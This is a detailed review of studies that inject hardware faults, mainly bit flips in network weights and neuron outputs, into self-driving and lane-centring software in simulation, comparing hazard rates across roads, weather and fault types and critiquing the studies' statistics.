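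All 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. One drive had no critical frames because the other vehicles stayed in another lane. In the other two drives, critical frames occurred when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. One of those drives also had critical frames in bends with no vehicle to follow, where losing the lane markings for a single frame could cause a hazard.

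By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. That comparison somewhat overstates the Bayesian method's advantage, because many of the random faults were brief hardware errors in DriveAV on motorways, while the chosen ones forced Apollo's variables to extreme values in town. Even with the same faults, random testing would have had difficulty finding hazards, because the 460 known ones are only about one in 640 of the possible faults on the three drives. Nobody knows how many hazards the Bayesian network missed, since finding out would require testing every possible fault.

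Jha and colleagues also did not model tyres, skidding or the road surface, so their margin calculation assumes that the car can always brake at the same rate. On ice, the true margin would be smaller, and some faults that the method classed as harmless would be critical.

### Why random hardware faults did so little

The hardware tests most closely resembled real bit flips. Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the results of individual instructions on the graphics processor, 800 times in each of three DriveAV motorway scenarios. About 1.9% of these faults changed the steering, throttle or brake commands without warning, and another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. None of the 2,400 runs produced a hazard, but the true hazard rate could still be as high as about one in 800.

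Jha and colleagues give three reasons why a fault may not cause a collision. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so it soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands, which dampens brief errors. Finally, in many scenes there is nothing nearby for the car to hit.

Repeated recalculation gives less protection against a corrupted weight, because every recalculation uses the same wrong number. Jha and colleagues didn't test this case, since they assumed that ECC protected the memory. They tested longer faults in the outputs of software modules, lasting 10 to 100 frames. In one run, DriveAV made up for 30 frames of faulty throttle by braking afterwards. In another, 30 frames of full throttle began so late that the car couldn't stop in time. At 7.5 frames a second, 30 frames is four seconds, while a corrupted weight can last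 for the whole journey.

### Why a wrong output is not a wrong weight

The OpenPilot study and the Bayesian search both mainly corrupted values that one part of the software passes to another, such as a lane position or an obstacle's type. This is a good way to test the planning and control software that receives them. It says much less about memory faults, because the risk from a corrupted weight depends on two things:

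chance of a hazard = chance that the fault causes a given output error × chance that this error causes a hazard

The probability that a flipped bit causes a hazard is the probability that it produces a particular output error times the probability that this error leads to a hazard, summed over all possible output errors. Tests on module outputs measure only the second probability. In OpenPilot, the 99.8% hazard rate for wrong lane positions shows that the controller could not handle them, but not how often a flipped bit would produce them, and it might almost never do so.

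Injected errors also differ from those caused by corrupted weights. A tester typically changes one value and leaves the rest correct, so another sensor or program can compensate. A corrupted weight in an early layer of a network like Supercombo can simultaneously distort the lane lines, the planned path and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The size of the error changes with every image, and the error may vanish in one scene and return in the next. An end-to-end model such as LBC doesn't have a separate list of obstacles for a tester to corrupt.

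Researchers still use output faults when the cause of an error doesn't matter. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction and corrupted the output of its perception software. The errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision overall, and missed vehicles multiplied them by 5.2. The method deliberately leaves out faults inside the perception software, so the figures apply whether an error came from a bit flip, fog or poor training.

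### Neurons and weights in CARLA, 2022

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) injected faults inside LBC's network. They replaced either a weight or the output of a neuron, which is the value one unit calculates at one position in the image, with a random number from a fixed range. For each setting, they drove each of four combinations of town, route and weather five times.

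| Corruption | Range of the new value | Runs completed, of 20 | Collisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 | 16 |
| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −50 to 50 | 5 | 14 |
| One neuron in every layer | −100 to 100 | 0 | 20 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 | 3 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 | 4 |

The model completed 80% of its runs with a corrupted weight, the same share as in 120 fault-free runs, although its path looked less stable in the videos. With only 20 runs per setting, the true completion rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that weight faults had less effect because a network has a huge number of weights and doesn't use all of them for every input.

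That is plausible, but an earlier study of image classifiers suggests the opposite. According to *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), that study found neurons to be 50 times more resilient than weights. This is consistent with how convolutional layers reuse each weight across the whole image, whereas a wrong neuron output starts at a single position.

The design of the CARLA experiment may explain much of the difference. A weight set to 1,000 has no effect when its input is 0, but overwriting a neuron's output with 1,000 bypasses this first chance of masking, so the neuron always passes that value on. The weight tests also covered only part of the network, because the code chose from roughly the first 60 filters of a layer, and the larger layers in this type of network have several hundred.

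The value ranges don't match what single bit flips produce either. In the 32-bit format, flipping one bit of a typical weight of 0.01 gives a value either below 2 or above 10^36. Values in the hundreds are realistic for the 16-bit format, where flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 655.

How long a fault lasts also matters. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes tests that kept each weight fault in place for 1,000 images but chose a new neuron fault for every image, which matches how long each kind of fault lasts in real memory. Piazzesi and colleagues injected faults at every simulation step, and their code appears to have picked a new location each time, for both weights and neurons. If so, no single weight stayed corrupted for a whole drive, and their results probably understate the effect of a lasting fault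 in a sensitive weight.

The driving situation mattered here too. With one neuron set to a value between -1,000 and 1,000, LBC completed four of five runs on one route in Town01, the simulated town where it had been trained, and none on the other three routes. The reason is unclear because the routes differed in length and number of turns as well as weather, and a longer drive gives random faults more chances to do damage.

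Without injected faults, LBC completed only 15 of 30 runs on one Town02 route but 28 of 30 on a Town01 route in the same mix of weather. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that bad weather may have contributed to the Town02 result, but weather alone does not explain the difference between the routes.

### The turn to weights

*Reliable Operation of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous Driving Systems*, an undated set of slides by Yang, Smirni and colleagues, describes early tests that flipped two bits in one weight of the LBC driving model. Some faults sent the car off the road at once. Others made the car take corners too wide or run red lights, and it ran more red lights in bad weather. Sharp turns made lane departures and crashes more likely. The slides give no numbers, so these findings are only qualitative.

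Later studies searched for the most dangerous weights instead of choosing weights at random. Schmedding and colleagues ranked weights by their influence on the model's output. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to flip the bits, using rules about following distance and lane position similar to those in the 2018 OpenPilot study.

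## Faults in the most influential weights of two driving systems, 2024

Schmedding and colleagues flipped pairs of bits in single weights of LBC and of OpenPilot's network, Supercombo, and ran the corrupted models in CARLA. When they picked the weights at random, 5.9% of the LBC tests and 2.6% of the OpenPilot tests led to a hazard. When they used the 50 weights they ranked as most influential, the rates rose to 14% and 22.7%. In *Examining the Robustness of an Advanced Self-Driving System* (2023), Schowitz, an undergraduate in the group, had already used targeted faults to look for the weakest parts of one fully autonomous system.

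### The two networks

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained LBC in two steps. They first trained a model that received a map of the simulated town showing every car, pedestrian and traffic light. They then used that model to train a second one that had no map, and the fault tests use this second model. Most of it is ResNet-34, a standard image-processing network. Three more layers enlarge ResNet-34's output, and four small branches, one for each route command, turn it into waypoints.

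Each branch produces five heat maps of the image, one per waypoint. Each waypoint is the average position in its heat map, weighted by intensity, so even a huge error cannot normally place it outside the image. An error within the image can still do harm, because a small shift near the horizon corresponds to a large distance on the road. If a fault made a heat map uniform, the waypoint would land in the centre of the image, which Chen and colleagues note corresponds to a point infinitely far ahead.

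The controller fits a circular arc to all five waypoints and steers towards a point on it. It calculates the target speed from the spacing of the waypoints and brakes only when that speed falls below 2 km/h. Fitting an arc evens out small errors, but one waypoint far from the others can still distort the arc.

Supercombo uses a different image network, EfficientNet-B2, followed by a separate group of layers for each kind of output. The outputs total 6,472 numbers, according to *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023). The network reuses some of them as a summary of earlier images, so a corrupted weight can distort an output both directly and through errors in that summary.

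OpenPilot has since moved to much larger networks. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a production version whose image encoder alone has 352.9 million weights, about 60 times the number counted in Supercombo for the 2024 tests.

### Test drives and hazards

For each test, Schmedding and colleagues changed one weight and saved the corrupted network to a file, which the driving software loaded before the run, so the fault was present for the whole drive. The main tests all used a curved road in cloudy weather, and each system had the same starting position, speed and random seed every time.

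The researchers detected the hazard of following too closely by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the car's speed and comparing the result with a safe time gap. They give 0.1 metres outside the lane as an example of the limit for the lane-departure hazard. They do not state the time gap or the minimum speed they used. Crossing a lane line counted as a lane invasion, which is not a hazard in itself. A collision ended the run. LBC had no vehicle ahead, so only the lane hazard was possible for it.

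### Billions of possible faults

A fault site is a weight plus the bit or bits that flip. The number of sites grows quickly with the number of flips, even when all the flips are in the same weight.

| | LBC | Supercombo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 21,268,928 | 5,811,616 |
| Single flips | 681 million | 186 million |
| Double flips, as published | 21.1 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Double flips, distinct | 10.5 billion | 2.9 billion |
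| Triple flips, as published | 633 billion | 173 billion |
| Triple flips, distinct | 105 billion | 29 billion |

The published totals for double and triple flips are too high because they count each ordering of the same flips separately. The totals are the number of weights times 32 × 31 for double flips and times 32 × 31 × 30 for triple flips. Flipping bit 3 and then bit 7 gives the same corrupted weight as flipping bit 7 and then bit 3, so the true totals are half and one sixth of the published ones, respectively.

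Even after the correction, there are too many double flips to test them all. At one minute per run, testing every distinct double flip in LBC would take about 20,000 years. If the two flips could be in different weights, there would be about 2 × 10^17 pairs.

The LBC total equals the 21,267,648 convolutional weights in ResNet-34 plus 320 for each of the four command branches, so the study apparently did not include the three layers between ResNet-34 and the branches.

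### How to rank 21 million weights

To find dangerous faults faster, Schmedding and colleagues borrowed a score from Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, who had devised it to find parts of a network that engineers can delete. The importance of a weight w is the squared change in the network's error E when that weight becomes zero:

importance = (E(w) − E(0))²

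Calculating this exactly would mean testing the network again for every weight. The shortcut uses the gradient g, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For a small change Δw, the error changes by about g × Δw. Setting the weight to zero is a change of −w, so:

E(0) ≈ E(w) − g × w

importance ≈ (g × w)²

Standard training software calculates the gradients of all the weights together, so it can score millions of them quickly. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a score of (0.5 × 0.02)², or 0.0001.

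Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of more than 93% between their estimates and the true effects, but they tested the removal of whole filters, which are groups of weights, from image classifiers, not bit flips. Flipping the sign changes a weight by −2w, which doubles the estimated effect for every weight and leaves the ranking unchanged. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, and the estimate is again proportional to g × w. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) uses this relationship to search for the most harmful exponent bits.

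The estimate holds only for small changes. For the weight of 0.5, it predicts that flipping the top exponent bit would raise the error by about 3 × 10^36, which is impossible in LBC if the waypoints stay inside the image. Once a weight has become that large, it may hardly matter whether it started at 0.5 or 0.005, so a weight with a low score could do as much damage as one with a high score.

Ranking the weights before choosing the bits can also miss the most harmful bit in a network because, as *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* points out, that bit may belong to a weight that is not near the top of the list. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that when the same bit was flipped in different intermediate results of a small image classifier, the loss of accuracy depended strongly on the value before the flip.

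The scores also depend on the images used to calculate the gradients. Schmedding and colleagues used comma2k19, a collection of real driving footage, for both networks. LBC learned to drive in CARLA, so its ranking is based on images quite unlike those in its training and the fault tests. A weight that matters mainly in heavy rain would get a low score if the footage contained little rain.

### Hazards from random and high-ranked weights

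Neither system had a hazard in the fault-free runs. The table shows how often faulty runs led to one.

| Weights with two flipped bits | LBC | 95% interval | OpenPilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 5.9% | 4.6–7.5% | 2.6% | 1.8–3.8% |
| 500 highest-ranked | 12% | 9.4–15% | 10.8% | 8.4–14% |
| 50 highest-ranked | 14% | 7–26% | 22.7% | 13–36% |

The published results do not include these intervals. They were calculated by treating each weight as one observation, because Schmedding and colleagues do not state how many times they drove with each fault. They must have driven OpenPilot more than once per fault, since they report a collision rate of 0.1% for the top 500 weights, and a single collision in 500 runs would be 0.2%. For the top 50, a rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 runs, or eight per weight, and twenty per weight would fit all the hazard and accident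 rates. The LBC rates in the table are consistent with a single run per weight.

Extra runs with the same fault reduce uncertainty less than runs with new faults. If the top-50 tests consisted of 1,000 independent runs, the interval for OpenPilot would shrink from 13–36% to about 20–25%. But those runs would still cover only 50 weights, probably with one of the 496 possible bit pairs in each, so the wider interval is safer to use.

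Faults in the 500 highest-ranked weights caused about twice as many hazards as random faults in LBC and four times as many in OpenPilot. In LBC, there is no good evidence that faults in the top 50 are more hazardous than faults in the top 500, because 14% of 50 weights is only seven. In OpenPilot, random faults mostly made the car follow too closely (2.0% of runs, against 0.6% for leaving the lane), whereas faults in the top 50 mostly made it leave its lane (16.3%, against 7.9% for following too closely).

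Schmedding and colleagues found that about one random fault in 17 caused a hazard in LBC. This suggests that dangerous faults are not as rare as they imply when they compare finding critical faults to looking for a needle in a haystack and argue that 1,000 random injections are unlikely to catch the rare ones. At that rate, roughly 620 million of the 10.5 billion distinct double flips would be hazardous. The top 500 weights together have only 248,000 possible double flips, of which about 30,000 would be hazardous at a rate of 12%. Protecting only these weights would therefore prevent about one hazardous fault in 20,000.

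A disturbance in memory is no more likely to hit influential weights than others, so the hazard rate for randomly chosen weights is the better estimate of the danger from an accidental double flip that reaches the model. Testing the high-ranked weights helps find examples of dangerous behaviour with fewer simulations, though this advantage may depend on which bits flip. When Zhao and colleagues later used the same ranking on OpenPilot but flipped only sign bits, they found hazard rates close to those of fault-free driving.

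### One second or fifty

In LBC, hazards typically appeared between one and two seconds into the run, and every one ended in an accident. OpenPilot had accidents in at most 0.5% of runs, even with faults in its top 50 weights, partly because it handed control back to the driver in about a fifth of the faulty runs.

*Pitfalls of Deep Neural Networks in Automotive Environments*, an earlier abstract about tests of two such systems, concluded that fully autonomous cars are more susceptible to faults than driver-assistance systems. The 2024 figures support this for accidents, and for hazards from random faults, but OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system, had the higher rate of hazards from faults in the top 50 weights. The two systems also differ in their networks, their traffic and whether a driver can step in, so the comparison cannot show that full autonomy is the cause.

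OpenPilot's hazards took much longer to develop. Random faults typically caused hazards after five to ten seconds. Faults in high-ranked weights caused none in the first 15 seconds, so a test that stopped after ten seconds would have missed all the hazards they caused. These hazards became more frequent towards 50 seconds, although the fault had been there from the start. Small errors may have built up, or the fault may have had little effect until the road or the traffic changed.

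### Early layers, late layers and command branches

Schmedding and colleagues also looked more closely at four corrupted versions of LBC, each with a fault in a different layer. The results below are without added protection.

| Layer with the fault | Runs with a lane invasion | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 37 | 92.5% | 100% |
| 38 | 53.3% | 84.7% |

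The researchers conclude that faults in earlier layers are more harmful because the error can spread through more layers. This is plausible, but four faults are too few to establish it. These four are also unusual, since most faults in the main tests caused no accident. The results are better evidence that the same fault can have different outcomes in different runs, since the fault in layer 38 led to an accident in most runs but not all.

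For that fault, at least 31% of runs had an accident without a recorded lane invasion, so counting lane invasions alone would miss these accidents. The car may have left the road on a side with no neighbouring lane.

The importance scores give some further support for the idea that early layers matter more. High-ranked weights can be in any layer, but the highest are mostly in the early layers of both networks. A possible explanation is that convolutional layers reuse each weight across the image, and early layers do so at many more positions, so changing an early weight alters many more values. LBC's camera image is 384 by 160 pixels, and the first layer of ResNet-34 applies each of its weights at 192 × 80, or 15,360, positions. By the last layers, the image has shrunk to 12 by 5, so each weight applies at only 60 positions.

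Of the 40 convolutional layers in the study, 36 are in ResNet-34 and each command branch has one, so layers 37 and 38 are probably in two of the branches. Unlike a weight in the shared layers, each weight in a branch contributes to only one heat map and can therefore move only one waypoint. Schmedding and colleagues show an example in the left-turn branch, where four waypoints were correct and the fifth was clearly wrong. The controller tried to fit an arc to all five, so the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

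On a route without left turns, that fault would appear harmless no matter how many times the researchers repeated the run. Accident rates for branch faults are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the route, and Schmedding and colleagues do not give the route for the four models in the table.

They also suggest that inactive branches make LBC more resilient, but the benefit must be tiny for random faults. The four branches together hold 1,280 of the 21.3 million weights, or 0.006%, so a set of 1,000 random faults would probably include none in a branch.

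### Which bits cause the hazards

In another set of tests on LBC's top 500 weights, Schmedding and colleagues compared four types of fault. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the fraction. This ranking makes sense given how often each type changes the exponent.

Eight of the 32 bits are exponent bits and 24 are not. If the positions are random, the chance that a double flip includes at least one exponent bit is:

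1 − (24/32 × 23/31) ≈ 44%

For a triple flip it is:

1 − (24/32 × 23/31 × 22/30) ≈ 59%

The top exponent bit alone gives the same order.

| Type of fault | Chance of changing the exponent | Chance of flipping the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 100% | 12.5% |
| Three random bits | 59% | 9.4% |
| Two random bits | 44% | 6.3% |
| One fraction bit | 0% | 0% |

More flips are therefore more dangerous mainly because they are more likely to hit the exponent. The 5.9% hazard rate for random double flips in LBC is close to the 6.3% chance that a double flip hits the top exponent bit. The top bit may have caused most of those hazards, or the similarity may be a coincidence. A list of the flipped bits in the hazardous runs would settle this. The comparison had no separate group for the sign bit, so it cannot show how dangerous sign flips are.

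On a computer with working ECC, some triple flips would be a greater concern than the single exponent flips that did the most harm in these tests, because those triple flips could reach the model and the single flips would not.

### Cloud, rain and other roads

Schmedding and colleagues tested the four types of fault in cloudy weather, which they call easy, and in rain, which they call challenging. They chart the results and give one overall ranking of the fault types, but do not state hazard rates for either kind of weather or how much worse the faults were in rain.

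They also tested faults in the top 500 weights on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at a junction, in a mix of cloudy, rainy, sunset and wet conditions. They mainly wanted to test a protection that limits extreme values inside the network, and they report that it helped on all three roads and in all the weather conditions. They again show the unprotected results in charts and do not discuss which road or weather was worst.

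Schmedding and colleagues report fault-free hazard rates only for the curved road under cloud, so even exact rates would not show whether the faults and the weather interact.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, LBC's baseline performance varied with the weather and the simulator version. In one version of CARLA, LBC completed all its routes on empty roads in an unfamiliar town when it had trained in that kind of weather. It completed 70% in two new kinds of weather, light rain at sunset and sunset after rain. The model that drove from the map instead of the camera still completed 100%, so the difference came from what the camera showed. In an older version of the simulator with different graphics, LBC completed all its routes in both familiar and new weather. Depending on the simulator version, a higher hazard rate in the rain could therefore come partly from LBC's ordinary driving errors.

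Rain may not be harder for LBC than cloudy weather. Chen and colleagues trained it in heavy rain at noon, clear weather at noon, clear weather after rain and a clear sunset, but not in cloudy weather. Schmedding and colleagues describe cloudy weather as ideal because it gives good visibility without glare, but heavy rain at noon may be closer to the conditions LBC was trained in.

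## Lane centring on three roads in daylight, night and rain, 2026

The 2024 tests did not show whether a corrupted weight does more harm in bad weather. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) report results for three roads, each in daylight, at night and in rain. They flipped one bit in every weight of a network that finds lane lines, then drove a simulated car with the faults that looked worst. The car left its lane in two runs in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. These counts are too small to show that rain makes faults more dangerous, but the steering data also suggest that it does and are less likely to be due to chance.

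### From lane lines to the steering wheel

*YOLOP* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of the same name, designed to detect vehicles and other objects, mark the area where the car can drive, and mark the lane lines in a single camera image. Shared layers process the image first, then three separate branches each produce one output.

Lane centring uses only the lane lines. Conventional software converts them to a view from above, fits a curve to each line and calculates the centre of the lane. A controller then steers towards a point on that centre line some distance ahead:

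steering wheel angle = −arctan(e / d) × k

Here e is the sideways distance to the lane centre at the target point, d is how far ahead that point is, and k converts the angle of the road wheels into the angle of the steering wheel. For example, if the target point is 10 metres ahead and k is 16, a sideways distance of half a metre turns the steering wheel by about 46 degrees. The formula uses only the current estimate of the lane centre, so it does not smooth out a wrong estimate.

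All three roads were three-lane motorways with broken lane markings. One was straight, and one, the "winding" road, curved to the left. The third was also straight, but after two seconds another vehicle moved across from the right and could hide the markings. Hegde and colleagues simulated each road in daylight, at night and in rain with SCANeR, a commercial simulator for the car industry. The car travelled at only 12 km/h, so it covered about 77 metres in each 23-second run, while the network processed 460 images.

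### Three images first, then a drive

Driving with every possible fault would have taken about 30 years of computing, so the researchers began with an open-loop search. For each of the nine combinations, they flipped the top bit of each of the 7.94 million weights in turn, gave the faulty network three images of critical moments on that road, and measured how far the calculated lane centre moved. This took about 6,600 hours on a single processor core, or 660 hours on their cluster.

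They then selected the 1,000 faults with the largest effects for each combination of road and condition, and drove the car with each one. They inserted each fault before the drive began and left it in place throughout. The 9,000 drives took another 33 hours, and the whole procedure took about a fortieth of the time needed to drive with every fault.

The search covered every weight but tested only one bit in each, out of 32 if the weights use the usual format. Hegde and colleagues call it the most significant bit, which could mean the sign bit or the top exponent bit. The sign bit seems more likely, because flipping the top exponent bit should usually ruin the lane lines completely, and the largest error on the straight road was only 4.1 centimetres. If so, the search left out the exponent flips that caused the most hazards in LBC. Working ECC would correct either kind of single-bit flip.

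Three images were enough to separate disruptive faults from harmless ones, at least in daylight. The researchers checked this by driving on each road with 200 high-impact faults, 200 low-impact faults and 200 that had shown no effect. On the straight road, the high-impact faults turned the steering wheel by up to 460 degrees. The other two groups turned it by no more than 24 degrees, close to the fault-free peak of 22.

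However, the images did not reliably predict the size of the disturbance. With the example values above, an error of 4.1 centimetres would turn the steering wheel by only about 4 degrees. The same faults evidently had much larger effects on some images from the drive. A weight that matters only in an unusual scene could therefore get a low rank and never reach the driving test.

### Faults that cannot affect the lane lines

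No fault in layers 15 to 33 moved the lane centre on any of the three roads, whether in daylight, at night or in rain. The weights YOLOP uses to find lane lines are in the shared layers, 0 to 14, and the lane-line branch, layers 34 to 42. Layers 15 and 16 have no weights, layers 17 to 24 detect objects, and layers 25 to 33 mark the drivable area.

A fault in the object-detection branch cannot affect the predicted lane lines in any conditions, whereas a fault that is masked because an input is zero can take effect when the light changes. Hegde and colleagues put about 41% of randomly chosen faults in the first group. Engineers can identify the layers in that branch from the network's diagram, without injecting faults, and leave them out of a lane-centring test.

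The same faults can still be dangerous in a car that also uses YOLOP to detect vehicles. In a thesis from the same university in Turin, *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) checked all three outputs in open-loop tests on recorded driving videos, adding random noise to groups of weights instead of flipping single bits. With the most damaging pattern of noise, three of four tests on one group in layer 24 spoiled only the object detection. In layer 31, two of three tests on one group changed only the drivable area.

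Lane lines were the most fragile of the three outputs. Munir added noise to isolated weights and tested the model on a city video. At least one output became unusable in 11 of 385 tests. In nine of those 11, the noise was in layer 40, near the end of the lane-line branch.

### Early layers and the lane-line branch

The layers most sensitive to faults differed between roads. Among the largest 5% of errors in the image tests by Hegde and colleagues, faults in the early shared layers stood out on the winding road and the road with an obstacle, while faults in the output branch stood out on the straight road. The largest errors were 4.1 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres on the winding road and 1.3 metres on the road with an obstacle.

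In the driving tests, faults in the output branch caused the largest disturbances in all conditions, while the controller mostly compensated for faults in earlier layers. This may be because the error from an early fault changes from image to image, so the steering errors partly cancel out, while a fault near the output shifts the estimated lane centre the same way each time. The researchers did not test this explanation.

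The result seems to conflict with the LBC study, in which the highest-ranked weights were mostly in early layers. But that ranking came from recorded images, and in this study's own tests on recorded images, the early layers also mattered most on two of the three roads. The driving-test finding is also hard to assess because Hegde and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 faults were in each part of the network, and they give the contribution of the output layers only as "from 1% to 62%". If most of the selected faults on some roads were in the output layers, those layers would cause most of the large disturbances there even if their faults were no worse than the others.

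### Nine combinations of road and weather

The table shows how often the 1,000 selected faults disturbed the drive. A disturbance is strong if the peak steering angle or sideways acceleration was more than 1.5 times its fault-free value. The last column counts runs in which a measure of the ride's overall acceleration exceeded 0.315 m/s², the level at which passengers begin to feel discomfort.

| Road and conditions | Fault-free peak steering | Strong steering disturbance | Strong sideways acceleration | Uncomfortable ride |
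|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, daylight | 22° | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Straight, night | 23° | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Straight, rain | 25° | 3.8% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Winding, daylight | 68° | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Winding, night | 63° | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Winding, rain | 68° | 2.3% | 39.7% | 1.2% |
| Obstacle, daylight | 5° | 12.6% | 44.4% | 1.8% |
| Obstacle, night | 3° | 70.2% | 66.0% | 4.0% |
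| Obstacle, rain | 10° | 35.1% | 44.8% | 0.6% |

The steering percentages cannot be compared between roads, because the threshold depends on how much the fault-free car steers. At night on the road with an obstacle, the fault-free car turned its steering wheel only 3 degrees, so anything above about 4 degrees counted as strong. On the winding road at night, the peak had to exceed about 95 degrees.

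The low threshold explains only part of the 70.2% figure. In about 60% of the runs at night with an obstacle, the steering wheel turned by more than 1.5 radians (86 degrees), which is a large movement on a straight road. This combination was also the worst by the comfort limit, which is the same for every road, but the gap was much smaller, with 4.0% of runs uncomfortable against 0.3% on the straight road at night.

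Hegde and colleagues attribute the result to the other vehicle, which left the network with too few visible lane markings. Having so few markings could also confuse a network without a fault. The researchers used one fault-free run per combination as the reference, which is too few to measure how much the steering varies from run to run.

The daylight check suggests that the simulation varies between runs. With an obstacle on the road, at least one of the 200 faults that could not affect the lane lines came with a steering peak of 14 degrees, about three times the fault-free value of 5. The fault cannot have caused this, so the difference must have come from the simulation. Such runs were probably uncommon in daylight, because only about 3% of randomly chosen faults came with a strong steering disturbance on that road. There was no such check at night, when about 99% of the runs with an obstacle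 differed from the reference. Repeating the fault-free night drive a few hundred times would show how many of the disturbances the faults caused.

The peak accelerations also need caution. A car turning in a circle of 5-metre radius at 12 km/h has a sideways acceleration of about 2.2 m/s². But the highest peaks in the nine combinations ranged from 5.6 to 13.9 m/s², and the top value is more than ordinary tyres can produce. These peaks may be brief jolts from sudden steering or artefacts of the simulator.

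### Why the car mostly stayed in its lane

At night, about 700 of the 1,000 faults on the road with an obstacle strongly disturbed the steering, but the car left its lane in only three night runs across all three roads combined. The researchers attribute this to the controller. When a wrong lane centre makes the car drift left, the next images show the lane further to the right, and the controller steers back if the network recognises the lane again.

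In one run, the fault was present from the start, but the car drove normally for 6.75 seconds, or about 135 images. The calculated lane centre then jumped, and the steering angle rose to 45 times its fault-free value. The car was furthest off course at 9.15 seconds, after which the controller brought it back. In a five-second test, this fault would have been classed as harmless.

The low speed made the controller's task much easier. At 12 km/h the car moves only 17 centimetres between images, so one bad image has little effect. For a typical car, turning the steering wheel by 86 degrees for one second at this speed moves the car about 20 centimetres sideways. At 60 km/h, the same turn would move it nearly five metres if the tyres held, because the sideways distance grows with the square of the speed. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Their finding that the controller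 masked more than 99% of the selected faults therefore applies to driving at about 12 km/h, and it would be risky to assume the same at motorway speed.

### Two, three and nine lane changes

A lane change here means the fault made the car leave its lane. Hegde and colleagues report rates of 0.2% to 0.9%, which are correct only if there were 1,000 runs in each condition. But they describe 1,000 runs on each of the three roads, or 3,000 per condition, which would reduce the rates to a third. The intervals below are not from the paper and treat every run as independent.

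| Conditions | Lane changes | Rate in 3,000 runs | 95% interval | Rate in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2 | 0.07% | 0.01–0.24% | 0.2% |
| Night | 3 | 0.10% | 0.02–0.29% | 0.3% |
| Rain | 9 | 0.30% | 0.14–0.57% | 0.9% |

With either number of runs, the difference between daylight and rain could be due to chance. If the two conditions were equally dangerous, 11 lane changes would split at least as unevenly as two and nine about 6.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.065). Comparing rain with daylight and night combined gives a p-value of about 0.02, or about 0.06 after correcting for the fact that any of the three conditions could have stood out. Nearly twice as many runs in each condition would give a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

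The runs are probably not independent. The same weight may have been among the 1,000 worst on all three roads, so nine lane changes could come from as few as three weights. The researchers state a margin of error of one percentage point, but that would require a random sample of about 9,600 runs, and they chose the worst faults. Even if that margin applied, it would be too wide for events that occur in 0.1% of runs.

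Hegde and colleagues chose the faults separately for each combination and do not state how much the lists for daylight and rain overlap. If the lists differ, the extra lane changes in rain could come from different faults, and the comparison would not show that the same fault is more dangerous in rain.

The steering data give a better reason to suspect that rain has an effect. On the straight road, the number of faults that strongly disturbed the steering rose from five in daylight to 38 in rain, and on the winding road it rose from five to 23. The fault-free steering peaks were almost the same in both conditions, so the thresholds were too. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still come from different lists of faults, or from drives varying more in rain even without a fault.

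The pattern was different on the road with an obstacle. Rain produced more strong steering disturbances than daylight but fewer uncomfortable rides (0.6% in rain, 1.8% in daylight). Night was worse than rain by both measures. The effect of weather therefore seems to depend on the road, which an average over all three roads would hide.

The researchers conclude that weather is more strongly linked to system failures than the complexity of the driving scenario is, and that the winding road in rain is the most prone to lane changes. The published counts do not show on which roads the lane changes happened, so readers cannot use them to check either claim.

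Rain probably affected lane centring through the camera. Hegde and colleagues attribute its effect to water droplets in the image combined with the fault, and don't mention a change in road grip. A wet road would have made little difference at 12 km/h, because the fault-free car's sideways acceleration never exceeded 0.32 m/s², about an eighth of what even a very slippery wet road allows.

### How many faults are dangerous

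Of the faults the researchers had selected as the worst, 0.2% to 0.9% seriously affected the car. Their conclusion mistakenly describes this as the share of all possible faults. If their search caught every dangerous fault, the nine lane changes in rain would correspond to about one in 2.6 million of the faults they tried on the three roads. The true rate could be far higher if three images were too few to catch them all. None of the 200 low-impact faults disturbed the steering much in daylight, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

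Hegde and colleagues also drove in daylight with 1,692 randomly chosen faults, the usual way to find the overall rate. They published only the steering and acceleration results, not the number of lane changes. On the straight road, 0.21% of the faults strongly disturbed the steering, compared with 3.29% with an obstacle and 55.23% on the winding road. The last figure conflicts with the main results, in which only 0.5% of the worst faults strongly disturbed the steering on the same road in daylight. Random faults can hardly disturb the steering a hundred times as often as the worst ones, so the two tests must have used different thresholds, or one of the figures is wrong.

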